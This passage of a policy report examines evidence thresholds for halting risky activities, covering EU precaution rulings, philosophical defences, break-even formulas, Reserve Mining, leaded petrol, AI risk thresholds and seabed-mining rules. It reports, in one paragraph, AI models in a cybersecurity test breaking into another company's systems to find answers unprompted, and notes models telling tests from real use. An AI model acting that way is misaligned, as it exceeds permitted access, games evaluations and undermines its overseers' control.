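In *Waddenzee*, the court asked only for an absence of *reasonable* doubt. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had pointed out that absolute certainty is almost impossible to attain. A government may still approve a damaging project for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and it compensates for the damage. The Netherlands nevertheless ended mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea in 2005.

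The rule works fairly well because it applies to particular places. Governments have already decided that these sites deserve more protection than most land and water, and a developer who is refused can often build somewhere else. The same standard would be much more burdensome if it applied to a whole technology, and for some technologies no operator could meet it.

### Where plausible risk begins

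Supporters also need a minimum for how plausible a risk must be, or any fear would justify a halt. The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, set one in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In December 1998 EU governments had withdrawn permission for four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. One was Pfizer's virginiamycin, which farmers had used for decades. Officials feared that it would breed resistant bacteria in livestock and that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people. Related drugs that hospitals needed for infections with few other treatments might then stop working.

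Pfizer argued that nobody had shown that this was happening. The EU's scientific committee on animal feed had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned the drug first. The court still upheld the EU's ban. It held that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, and that they could depart from the committee's conclusion if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

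But the judges would not accept a ban based on a "purely hypothetical" risk or unverified conjecture. The data available at the time had to support the risk adequately, even if they did not prove it. A government also could not insist on zero risk. The fear about virginiamycin met this standard because researchers had found resistant bacteria and knew how resistance passes from one kind to another, though they lacked proof that resistance from farms was making patients' infections untreatable.

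The 2011 *Monsanto* ruling, which the previous section gave as an example of a demanding standard, also used the words "purely hypothetical". European judges have therefore rejected conjecture both when they upheld a ban and when they made bans harder to justify. Their rulings differ on how much evidence beyond conjecture a regulator needs.

### The philosophical defence

Courts can point to a statute that requires precaution, but philosophers have had to explain why it is reasonable to give so much weight to a bad outcome when nobody knows how likely it is.

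Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general policy, this is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

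Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions. He takes the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds the fourth himself:

- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

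Disputes about particular cases are then mostly about whether the conditions hold. The second condition is often the hardest to satisfy. A fishing crew with no other work will care about the gains from driftnets, even if a diner who can order another fish may not care much.

Another argument for stopping rests on irreversibility and does not depend on a dislike of risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more later, an option that keeps their choices open has extra value. Suppose a mine would earn 10 if it proved harmless and do permanent damage worth 30 if it did not, and the chance of damage is one in five. Opening it today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so a planner who had to decide now would open it. But if a year's study would settle the question, and the study and the delay together cost 1, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 −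 1 = 7.

Waiting for a study loses its advantage if the study is unlikely to settle anything. The argument for waiting can even become a reason to act sooner, because inaction is sometimes the irreversible choice. Greenhouse gases, for example, accumulate while governments study them.

Liberals generally accept that a government may limit people's freedom to prevent harm to others. Several philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey extend this to severe, scientifically plausible harms whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a reply to the claim that a liberal state should not restrict lawful activity on disputed grounds. Simon Caney adds that with climate change, the people who gain from taking the risk are mostly not the people who would suffer from it. An operator's right to continue an activity looks weaker when other people bear the risk.

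Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), appeals to the record of past regulation. He argues that if regulators keep making the same type of serious error, they should look for a corrective. He thinks the recurring error is delay, because influential groups often profit from an activity in the short term while the harm is uncertain or falls on people who are far away or not yet born. His corrective combines the idea behind Rio Principle 15 with conditions meant to keep that idea from being applied too broadly.

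### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary principle rules out every option. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation would be expensive. But regulation creates possible risks too. Banning a pesticide may reduce the harvest, and halting an AI model that finds software flaws also keeps it from the people who would use it to fix them. The principle then forbids both the activity and the halt.

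An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how hard it can be to identify the cautious option. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Counting the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the possible results are:

| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
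|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite choice. It compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice would have been. That gap is at most 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing.

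Defenders reply to Sunstein that hardly anyone holds the version of the precautionary principle he attacks. Most versions cover only serious harms supported by some credible evidence, and most halts do not risk comparable harm. Steel turns this into a formal consistency requirement, under which a rule may not recommend a precaution that it would also condemn. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore has to apply the rule to the halt as well as to the activity. The tuna order passes this test easily because keeping Japan to its agreed quota put nobody in grave danger.

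Steel's other condition, efficiency, requires the regulator to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Together the two conditions make up what he calls proportionality. Interior Secretary Salazar's first drilling moratorium would probably have failed the efficiency condition, because nothing suggested that he had considered suspending rigs individually.

These replies deal with Sunstein's general claim, but cases remain hard when stopping and continuing both carry a plausible risk of grave harm. Steel would then raise the evidence requirement until the rule no longer forbids the precaution it recommends. I think a careful regulator would do this, but it comes close to comparing one risk with another, which critics of precaution wanted in the first place.

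Sunstein also objects that a milder principle is trivial, because everyone already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no excuse for inaction. The history of asbestos suggests that not everyone does, and the 2011 seabed opinion shows that even a mild principle can create a legal duty.

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson objected to treating the mere possibility of catastrophe as enough evidence to require a remedy, because someone can always describe a possible catastrophe that the remedy would cause. For example, nobody can rule out that cutting carbon emissions would lead to an economic collapse, and the collapse to a nuclear war.

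This seems decisive against a rule that requires action on any non-zero probability of disaster, such as Martin Peterson's. It does not count against a rule with a plausibility condition, such as Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic or the *Pfizer* test, which courts have applied. But plausibility has no agreed measure. It is fairly easy to judge when researchers have seen each step of a mechanism somewhere, as they had with antibiotic resistance, but much harder when the feared event has no precedent and the argument for it is mainly theoretical.

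### The evidence dilemma in AI

Some AI risks are of this harder kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that are useless or even harmful and hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society exposed.

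People who disagree about what to do support the description. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor took different sides in the debate over evidence-based policy, but all three belonged to the report's writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Rules made early can become outdated. Some existing rules apply to models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so these rules may now miss some of the models that matter. Waiting for proof is also a problem, because major legislation takes years and the tests that should supply the proof are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after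 release.

The dilemma favours a risk trigger only if one also accepts that acting late is usually worse than acting early, or that early measures are easier to reverse. The second claim is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that delays releasing such a model can still release it later, but it cannot recall the model once people have copies. The claim is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw access, though harm done in the meantime may still be permanent.

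If AI developers had to meet the *Waddenzee* standard and remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm, they could probably not release any frontier model, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Some people would welcome that result, but they should defend it as a general halt and not as an ordinary safety test. Responses to a plausible risk can also be much milder. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

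A later incident illustrates the dilemma more sharply. The safety report, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to. In September, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the safety report, discussed the break-in. Researchers had long warned that losing control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said that all three had now been present together in a real system.

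People eventually stopped the intrusion, but the panel warned that this did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. A government that had demanded proof in February would have received some only in July, after the break-in had happened. This supports acting on plausible risks, but not necessarily halting in February, since tighter containment of the test might have been enough.

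## The case for a threshold that moves with the stakes

Tightening the containment of an AI test costs much less than halting the work, so it seems reasonable to do it on weaker evidence. People who favour a moving threshold apply the same reasoning to every halt. They think the evidence required should fall as the possible loss grows, and as the halt gets cheaper, shorter and easier to reverse, so no single standard can suit both a week's pause at one mine and the closure of an industry.

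On this view, the evidence needed to halt an activity should depend on what is at stake. People who demand proof and people who would always act on a plausible risk both fix the standard before asking about the stakes. A rule can also respond to how uncertain the harm is, but both groups tend to treat uncertainty as either present or absent. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* notes that the political scientist Giandomenico Majone objected in 2002 to treating uncertainty this way.

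### The break-even probability

Suppose a halt costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real. Call the probability that it is real *p*. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pL*, while the halt costs *C* whether or not there was any danger. The halt therefore pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If the halt costs $10 million and the possible loss is $1 billion, the break-even probability is 1%. Suppose that before any warning the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Then a monitor gives a reading that is 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the regulator multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. The expected loss is now about $20 million, twice the cost of the halt, so the regulator should order it.

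A regulator who wanted to be 95% certain would need odds of 19 to 1, which would take a signal about 19,000 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Almost no single reading is that informative. On these figures, waiting for such a reading makes sense only if the halt costs about $950 million.

If a regulator follows the formula and halts activities at a probability of 2%, about 50 of every 51 halts will be false alarms. The 51 halts cost $510 million in total and prevent one loss of $1 billion, so the policy still saves money. But after 50 false alarms in a row, the regulator may find that nobody obeys the next order, and the formula doesn't include this risk unless someone adds it to *C*.

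The same reasoning gives the best threshold for the inspector in the first section, who scores 1,000 operations, 100 of them harmful, and halts those above a threshold *t*. With *d* at 1.35, if a missed harm is 10 times as bad as a halt, the best *t* is about 0.7, which stops 225 harmless operations and misses 25 harmful ones. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad, the best *t* drops to −1.1, which misses about one harmful operation but stops 778 harmless ones. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, the best threshold halts nearly everything, so it is worth considerable effort to get better evidence or find a less disruptive way to halt.

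This assumes that the halt prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even probability doubles. A company that stops while its competitors carry on may prevent very little of the loss.

### What waiting is worth

A short halt can also give the regulator time to learn more. Suppose stopping the activity for a month costs $1 million, and a study in that time shows whether the danger is real. The regulator then imposes the full $10 million halt only if it is. This plan has an expected cost of $1 million plus *p* × $10 million, against *p* × $1 billion for letting the activity continue. It is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 990, or about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the earlier break-even. The regulator's starting estimate was just below this new threshold, so almost any warning would justify the month's pause.

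This is the extra value that Arrow and Fisher identified, and it depends on the study. In the mine example from the previous section, the study was certain to settle the question. Suppose instead that it might fail to settle it, and that the planner would then open the mine anyway. Waiting is still better if the chance of an answer is above one in six, but below that the planner should open the mine now. A study also has no value if no result would change the decision.

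The advantage also disappears when the halt itself is hard to reverse. If a 90-day suspension would end a project, as the one at Empire Wind might have done, the regulator should weigh it as a permanent halt.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, examined a less obvious way the result can reverse. They modelled people whose consumption now may do damage later, while scientists gradually learn how bad the damage will be. Better knowledge will let these people adjust in time, which gives them less reason to hold back today. But it also makes their future consumption depend on news that has not arrived, and people who want to guard against bad news will consume less today. The second effect is larger only if their "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

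In one standard family of preferences, a single number γ describes a person's attitude to risk. At consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Economists often assume a value closer to 2, which makes expecting better science a reason for less prevention now, unless irreversibility is a stronger reason for more. Gollier and Treich concluded in a later chapter that the advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis" as a general rule.

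So the value of waiting is a good argument for a short pause before a single irreversible step when a study already under way is likely to give an answer. The argument is much less reliable for an activity such as burning fuel, where the choice is how much to cut each year and the damage builds up gradually.

### Asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior

American judges worked out a version of the moving threshold in the 1970s. The Reserve Mining Company processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972 over ordinary water pollution. In 1973 the case turned to public health, because the waste seemed to contain fibres very like asbestos and Duluth's drinking water came from the lake. Workers who breathed in asbestos dust had more cancer than other people, but nobody knew whether swallowing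 the fibres was harmful.

The evidence that it did was thin, as the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) shows. The trial court ordered a study comparing tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years with tissue from Houston, where the water had no such fibres. The Duluth samples were virtually free of the fibres. The plaintiffs' main medical witness had testified beforehand that if the fibres did not turn up in appreciable quantities, he would venture that there was no danger so far. The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to settle anything. Experiments on rats gave conflicting results. One expert calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four, but he had assumed twice the average concentration that the trial court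 found.

The trial judge closed the plant in April 1974, and the appeals court suspended the closure two days later. In March 1975 the appeals court ruled that harm to health was not "more likely than not". A rule requiring proof of serious harm would have ended the health case at that point. The court still ordered Reserve to stop dumping in the lake, because the medical theory was reasonable and the consequences would be serious if it proved true.

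The court would not order an immediate closure, though. Reserve had more than 3,000 employees, and the plant produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*. The workers' union argued that long unemployment might damage people's health more surely than the water would. The court suggested that Minnesota take no more than a year to decide on a disposal site on land, after which Reserve would have a reasonable time to build it. If the state and the company could not agree on a site, Reserve would have a year to wind the plant down.

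In the same ruling, the judges ordered faster action on the plant's dust, where the evidence of harm was stronger. People had demonstrably fallen ill from breathing asbestos, so Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions at once, with the aim of bringing the fibre count down to that of an ordinary city such as St Paul.

Reserve was also breaking state pollution rules, which gave the court a separate reason to act, so the case is not a pure test of the idea. The judges also gave no numbers. They criticised the trial judge for calling the danger "substantial", a word that measures neither probability nor consequences, but they themselves said only that the probability of harm from the water was low.

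The alarm about the water was probably false. Studies of Duluth's population failed to confirm a serious threat, according to EBSCO's account. Reserve moved its waste onto land in 1980, under a plan it had expected to cost $243 million. That is a lot to pay for a false alarm, even if the move also kept the waste out of the lake. An immediate closure on the same evidence would have been a much worse mistake.

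### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol posed a similar problem, but the outcome was different. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce it in steps over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that this wording required the agency to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. Such proof was hard to get, because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell where it came from.

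In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit restored the rules by five votes to four after a three-judge panel had struck them down. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger has "reciprocal elements of risk and harm", so a small risk of great harm can count as danger, as can a large risk of smaller harm. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The same is true in the break-even formula, where the required probability halves if *L* doubles and *C* stays fixed.

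Wright said less about *C* and addressed it indirectly. He observed that the EPA had reduced lead gradually rather than banning it. He also compared the rule on fuel additives with another section of the Act, under which the agency must show that a pollutant has an actual adverse effect before listing it for national air standards. He found this stricter test reasonable because a listing requires the states to impose a long series of controls. Congress had, in effect, demanded stronger evidence for the more disruptive response.

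The two rulings support each other less than their citations suggest. Wright had dissented from the panel's decision, the Eighth Circuit borrowed from that dissent in *Reserve Mining*, and Wright then cited *Reserve Mining* as a precedent. The idea was largely Wright's, and his court adopted it by one vote. But Congress adopted something close to it in 1977, when it amended the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The EPA was also right about lead. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average lead levels in Americans' blood had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

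### The European Commission's guidance

The European *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a broader version of the same approach. It covers cases where a first scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Under it, officials should not use the lack of a quantified probability as an excuse to do nothing, and they should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

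Most of the guidance is about choosing a response. The European Commission wants officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, to look for less restrictive measures that give the same protection, and to treat an uncertain risk much as they treat similar risks that scientists understand well. A total ban can be excessive in some cases but the only possible response in others. Officials can also fund research or warn the public. A measure should last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept, so new findings should determine when it ends, rather than a fixed date.

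The guidance departs from the break-even formula by giving public health more weight than economic considerations and by treating the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. Both choices are defensible, but they make the threshold hard to predict, since two honest officials could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

Some supporters of precaution dislike this development. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar John Applegate (2002) argues that negotiators and critics weakened the principle word by word. He objects in particular that the principle once restricted hazardous activities until the uncertainty was largely resolved, but has become one more way of managing risk. A supporter of a moving threshold would agree that the principle has changed in this way but consider the change an improvement.

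### Where the formula can go wrong

The worked example assumed its starting estimate of 0.1% without evidence. A regulator might base such an estimate for an ordinary mine on accident records, but a new technology has none. Vlek, who is sympathetic to precaution, accepts that formal risk calculations properly apply only to reasonably well-defined problems.

Supporters reply that a regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below *C*/*L*. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 10%, a halt is justified if the break-even is 0.1% and not if it is 20%. If the break-even falls within the range of estimates, they don't determine the answer, and a short pause with a study may be the best choice because it lowers the break-even. Supporters add that a regulator who allows an activity because nobody has proved it dangerous is also making a judgement about probability, usually without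 saying so, by treating the risk as lower than *C*/*L*.

This is a good answer for lead, which scientists knew was poisonous, though they disagreed about how much of it came from cars. It is less satisfying for a danger with no precedent, where credible estimates may range from almost zero to near certainty. The formula also cannot settle whether the two choices should be treated equally, which Narayanan and Kapoor would deny because they think only the restriction needs justifying.

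Very large losses cause a different problem. If *L* is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a $10 million halt breaks even at a probability of one in 10 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller, so anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe can justify almost any halt. In a footnote to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Wright said the court need not decide how remote a possibility could be and still count as danger, since the risk from lead was significant.

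One reply builds on Neil Manson's point that the remedy might also cause a far-fetched catastrophe, so the two remote possibilities may roughly cancel out. Another is to require a minimum of evidence before using the formula at all, as European courts do when they reject "purely hypothetical" risks. This makes the threshold less of a sliding scale, because below the minimum even the largest possible loss can't justify a halt. The concession seems worth making, provided the minimum applies to the quality of the evidence and not the size of the probability. Evidence for a small probability can be strong. For example, astronomers who have measured an asteroid's orbit may have excellent evidence for a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision.

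The most important practical objection is that whoever estimates *C* and *L* can steer the answer. In the worked example, a company that puts the cost of the halt at $100 million raises the break-even from 1% to 10%. Campaigners who put the possible loss at $10 billion lower it to 0.1%. Neither has to lie, since a company can count lost sales it would later recover, and campaigners can describe the worst case as the normal one. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism.

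Reserve Mining shows how much the losses from a halt can depend on the company. The trial judge believed that Reserve could afford to put its waste on land and had refused, so he saw closure as the only way to stop the dumping. By the time of the appeal, Reserve was offering to pay for the conversion. Ending the pollution now meant paying for a disposal site instead of losing a major plant, mainly because the company had changed its position.

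Regulators can limit this kind of steering by publishing ranges for *C* and *L*, having someone with no stake in the decision produce them, or agreeing the values before a case comes up. Graduated triggers for seabed mining are an example of agreeing values in advance. Records of what past halts cost can help check a company's forecasts. Courts can also ask for reasons, as they did with the drilling moratorium and the wind farm orders.

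Even honest totals of *C* and *L* don't show who bears them. The operator bears most of *C*, while *L* may fall on people who gain nothing from the activity. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whom Applegate discusses, thinks that errors are inevitable under uncertainty and that a precautionary rule properly puts the burden of those errors on the people who benefit from the hazard. A regulator who agrees could count each dollar of *L* as two or three, which would lower the threshold without changing its form.

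### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

Several researchers have proposed limits of this kind for AI. A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets a maximum probability for a given severity of harm. Older industries already use risk thresholds. British safety regulators, for example, generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This middle zone works like the break-even formula, weighted toward safety. The upper limit does not depend on *C* and applies however much the activity earns.

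In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about such ideas for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds one | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
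| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes them hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Between the upper and lower limits, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should be the basis for setting them | 0.59 |

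The experts favored thresholds but did not trust the estimates. Their responses averaged exactly 0 on whether the unreliable methods ruled out a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold. The results may slightly overstate support for thresholds because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and their questions may have implied that they were.

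To get around the unreliable estimates, Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions on capabilities, which are easier to test. Suppose society will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that someone uses AI to black out a region's power grid. If 20 groups try each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the total yearly risk is 1 in 5,000. A model could then make each group up to five times as likely to succeed without exceeding the limit, and testers could check for that level of help.

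The method still relies on guesswork, but moves it to an earlier stage, where people can argue about it before a product launch depends on the answer. If there are really 200 groups, the risk is 1 in 500 even without AI, and the limit makes no sense. The experts in the survey only mildly supported (0.56) using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

They were much surer about who should be involved. The statement that outsiders must be able to verify thresholds had the highest average in the survey, 1.56, and the statement that AI companies alone should set them had the lowest, −1.43. Outside checks would make it harder for a company to distort its figures. But the least certain number in the calculation, an estimate that 20 groups a year will attack the grid, is also the hardest to check, because an auditor cannot repeat it like a capability test.

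## Can serious harm be defined in advance? Deep-sea mining and bottom fishing

An auditor can check a limit only if it is stated in measurable terms. Critics of harm triggers doubt that "serious harm" can be defined this way. The doubt applies to risk triggers too, because officials who act on a plausible risk of serious harm also need to know what counts as serious.

Several companies want to mine the floor of the Pacific Ocean for nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has mined them commercially yet. A treaty already lets officials halt such mining to prevent serious harm, and governments have been working on the detailed rules since 2014.

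### The power to stop a mine

Article 162 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, reproduced in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, gives the International Seabed Authority's 36-member Council two ways to stop a mine. Paragraph 2(w) lets the Council issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend or adjust operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Paragraph 2(x) lets it close an area to mining where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm".

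Neither power requires proof of damage. Paragraph 2(w) sets no standard of evidence, and an order meant to prevent harm has to come before the harm. Paragraph 2(x) requires substantial evidence, but only of a risk. The 2011 advisory opinion fits this reading because it recognises a duty to act on plausible indications of risk. In its rules on exploring for nodules, the International Seabed Authority (2013) forbids prospecting where substantial evidence indicates a risk of serious harm. The same paragraph requires prospectors to follow Rio Principle 15, so weaker evidence presumably calls for milder precautions.

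The voting rules are less favorable to a halt. The original treaty required a three-quarters majority for an emergency order, which lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it. Governments rewrote these rules in 1994 to meet developed countries' objections, and the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) prevails wherever it conflicts with the older text. The new voting rules, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 3. Decision-Making*, removed the 30-day limit and lowered the majority to two-thirds. But they divided the Council into four chambers, and a majority in any one of them can block a decision. One chamber has four members, drawn from the eight countries that have invested most in seabed mining. Three of those four members could block an emergency order that the other 33 Council members supported.

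Refusing a mine in the first place is harder still. When the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

The draft mining code would let inspectors order a contractor to suspend work, and an inspector on board could act much faster than the International Seabed Authority's Council. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that delegates were still asking in July how such an order would differ from a suspension by the Council. In the latest draft, the Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text (Revision 3)* (2026), the glossary entry for "Temporary Suspension" is only a note that delegates have yet to discuss it.

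### What the definitions leave open

The 2013 exploration rules define serious harm as any effect of seabed activities that represents a "significant adverse change in the marine environment". The Authority must use its own rules and procedures, and internationally recognised standards, to decide which changes qualify. The 2026 draft keeps this wording almost unchanged and adds a reference to the best available science.

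An inspector could not apply this definition. It replaces "serious" with "significant" and relies on further, unfinished rules. It does not specify how large an area must be damaged, for how long, or how many animals must die. The draft also has "unlawful" in brackets before "significant", which means governments have not agreed on the word. If it stays, a contractor could argue that damage its contract allows is never serious harm, however extensive.

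The draft contains a rival version as well. Under it, an effect would count as serious harm if it met any one of five criteria:

- nature is unlikely to repair the damage within a reasonable period;
- affected populations become less able to replace themselves;
- habitats or ecosystems lose long-term productivity;
- species richness, biodiversity or habitat declines for more than a temporary period;
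- the effect meets some other criterion in the Authority's standards or its environmental plan for the region.

This is much more specific, and biologists could at least argue about it with data. The second, third and fourth criteria closely follow guidelines on deep-sea fishing that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued in 2008. But the FAO required a "significant" loss of species or habitat, while the seabed draft omits that word and sets no minimum area. Some sponges, corals and anemones live attached to nodules, which grow by a few millimetres in a million years. Removing the nodules from even a small patch therefore causes a loss of habitat that could not be called temporary. If read literally, the rival definition would mean that every nodule mine causes serious harm from its first day.

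Negotiators therefore have one definition that leaves almost everything undecided and another that may rule out the whole industry. Lobbying is part of the reason. *To mine or not to mine the deep seabed* (2024) traces how environmental groups and mining contractors tried to influence the definition between 2014 and 2019. The environmental groups seem to have influenced the wording more, but the contractors' interests may still prevail because "serious harm" remains largely undefined.

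In March 2025, delegates agreed that the code should refer to preventing "harmful effects", the treaty's more general wording, instead of "serious harm". This could make a contractor's everyday duties stricter, but it does not affect emergency orders, because Article 162 still uses "serious harm".

### A hundred squares of seabed

The most detailed attempt to quantify serious harm comes from a group led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that hopes to mine nodules, paid for the work. CSIRO's *Defining serious harm* summarises the group's 2024 proposal for a traffic-light system, which is a graduated trigger in this report's terms. Detectable harm is green and needs no extra management. Significant harm is orange, and the operator must reduce it. Serious harm is red, and mining must stop. Green turns to orange at the "threshold", and orange turns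 to red at the "limit".

Dunstan, Hosack and colleagues (2025), in *An operational risk-based process to assess and avoid serious harm*, show how a regulator could calculate the limit. They begin with a receptor, meaning any part of an ecosystem that mining might affect, such as a species, a habitat or a process. Since nobody knows how much damage mining will do, they assume that it destroys the whole receptor wherever it takes place, and that nothing grows back. The share of the receptor that remains is then simple to work out:

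share remaining = 1 − (area mined ÷ total area of the receptor)

In their example, the receptor is spread over 100 squares and the company mines one square per unit of time. They set the limit at 0.5, a figure they call arbitrary. After 50 squares, half the receptor is counted as lost and mining must stop. An inspector could enforce this rule from the ship's position records, without counting animals.

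The proposal defines its limit in two inconsistent ways, which would matter if a regulator copied it. In the equation, the limit is the share that must survive, since mining may continue while the share remaining is above it. In the text, the limit is the share that the company may destroy, since 0 means no mining and 1 means complete loss. The two definitions agree only at 0.5, the value in the example.

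| Limit | Squares the company may mine, by the equation | Squares the company may mine, by the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 |

Under the equation, a regulator who set the limit at 0.2 to be strict would let the company mine four-fifths of the area. Replacing the limit with 1 minus the limit is enough to correct the equation.

The company may mine more if it shows that the damage is less than total or that animals are returning. Suppose each square eventually regains half of what it lost, and gets halfway there in the time it takes to mine 20 more squares. With the recovery formula that Dunstan and colleagues use, the company could mine about 70 squares before reaching the limit. If every square recovered completely at the same pace, the company could mine all 100, and the total loss would never exceed about 36%.

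This is a clever way to assign the burden of proof, because a company that doesn't monitor the seabed must accept the worst-case assumption. The regulator still has to check the monitoring carefully, since the company collects the data and gains from a favourable result.

Dunstan and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves the regulator to decide both the limit and the total area of the receptor. The area may be easier to manipulate. Suppose a company leases 100 squares and a species of anemone lives only there. With a limit of 0.5, the company must stop after mining 50. If the regulator instead accepts that the anemone lives across 1,000 squares of the Pacific, the company can mine its entire lease and use only a fifth of what the limit allows. Other companies would then have to share the rest. Biologists often cannot say which area is right, because deep-sea surveys commonly find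 a single specimen of a species, which may be rare or just hard to catch.

The calculation also assumes that a receptor is scattered at random. Miners will choose the squares with the most nodules, so animals that need nodules could lose much more than half their numbers in the first 50 squares. The method would need detailed maps to correct for this.

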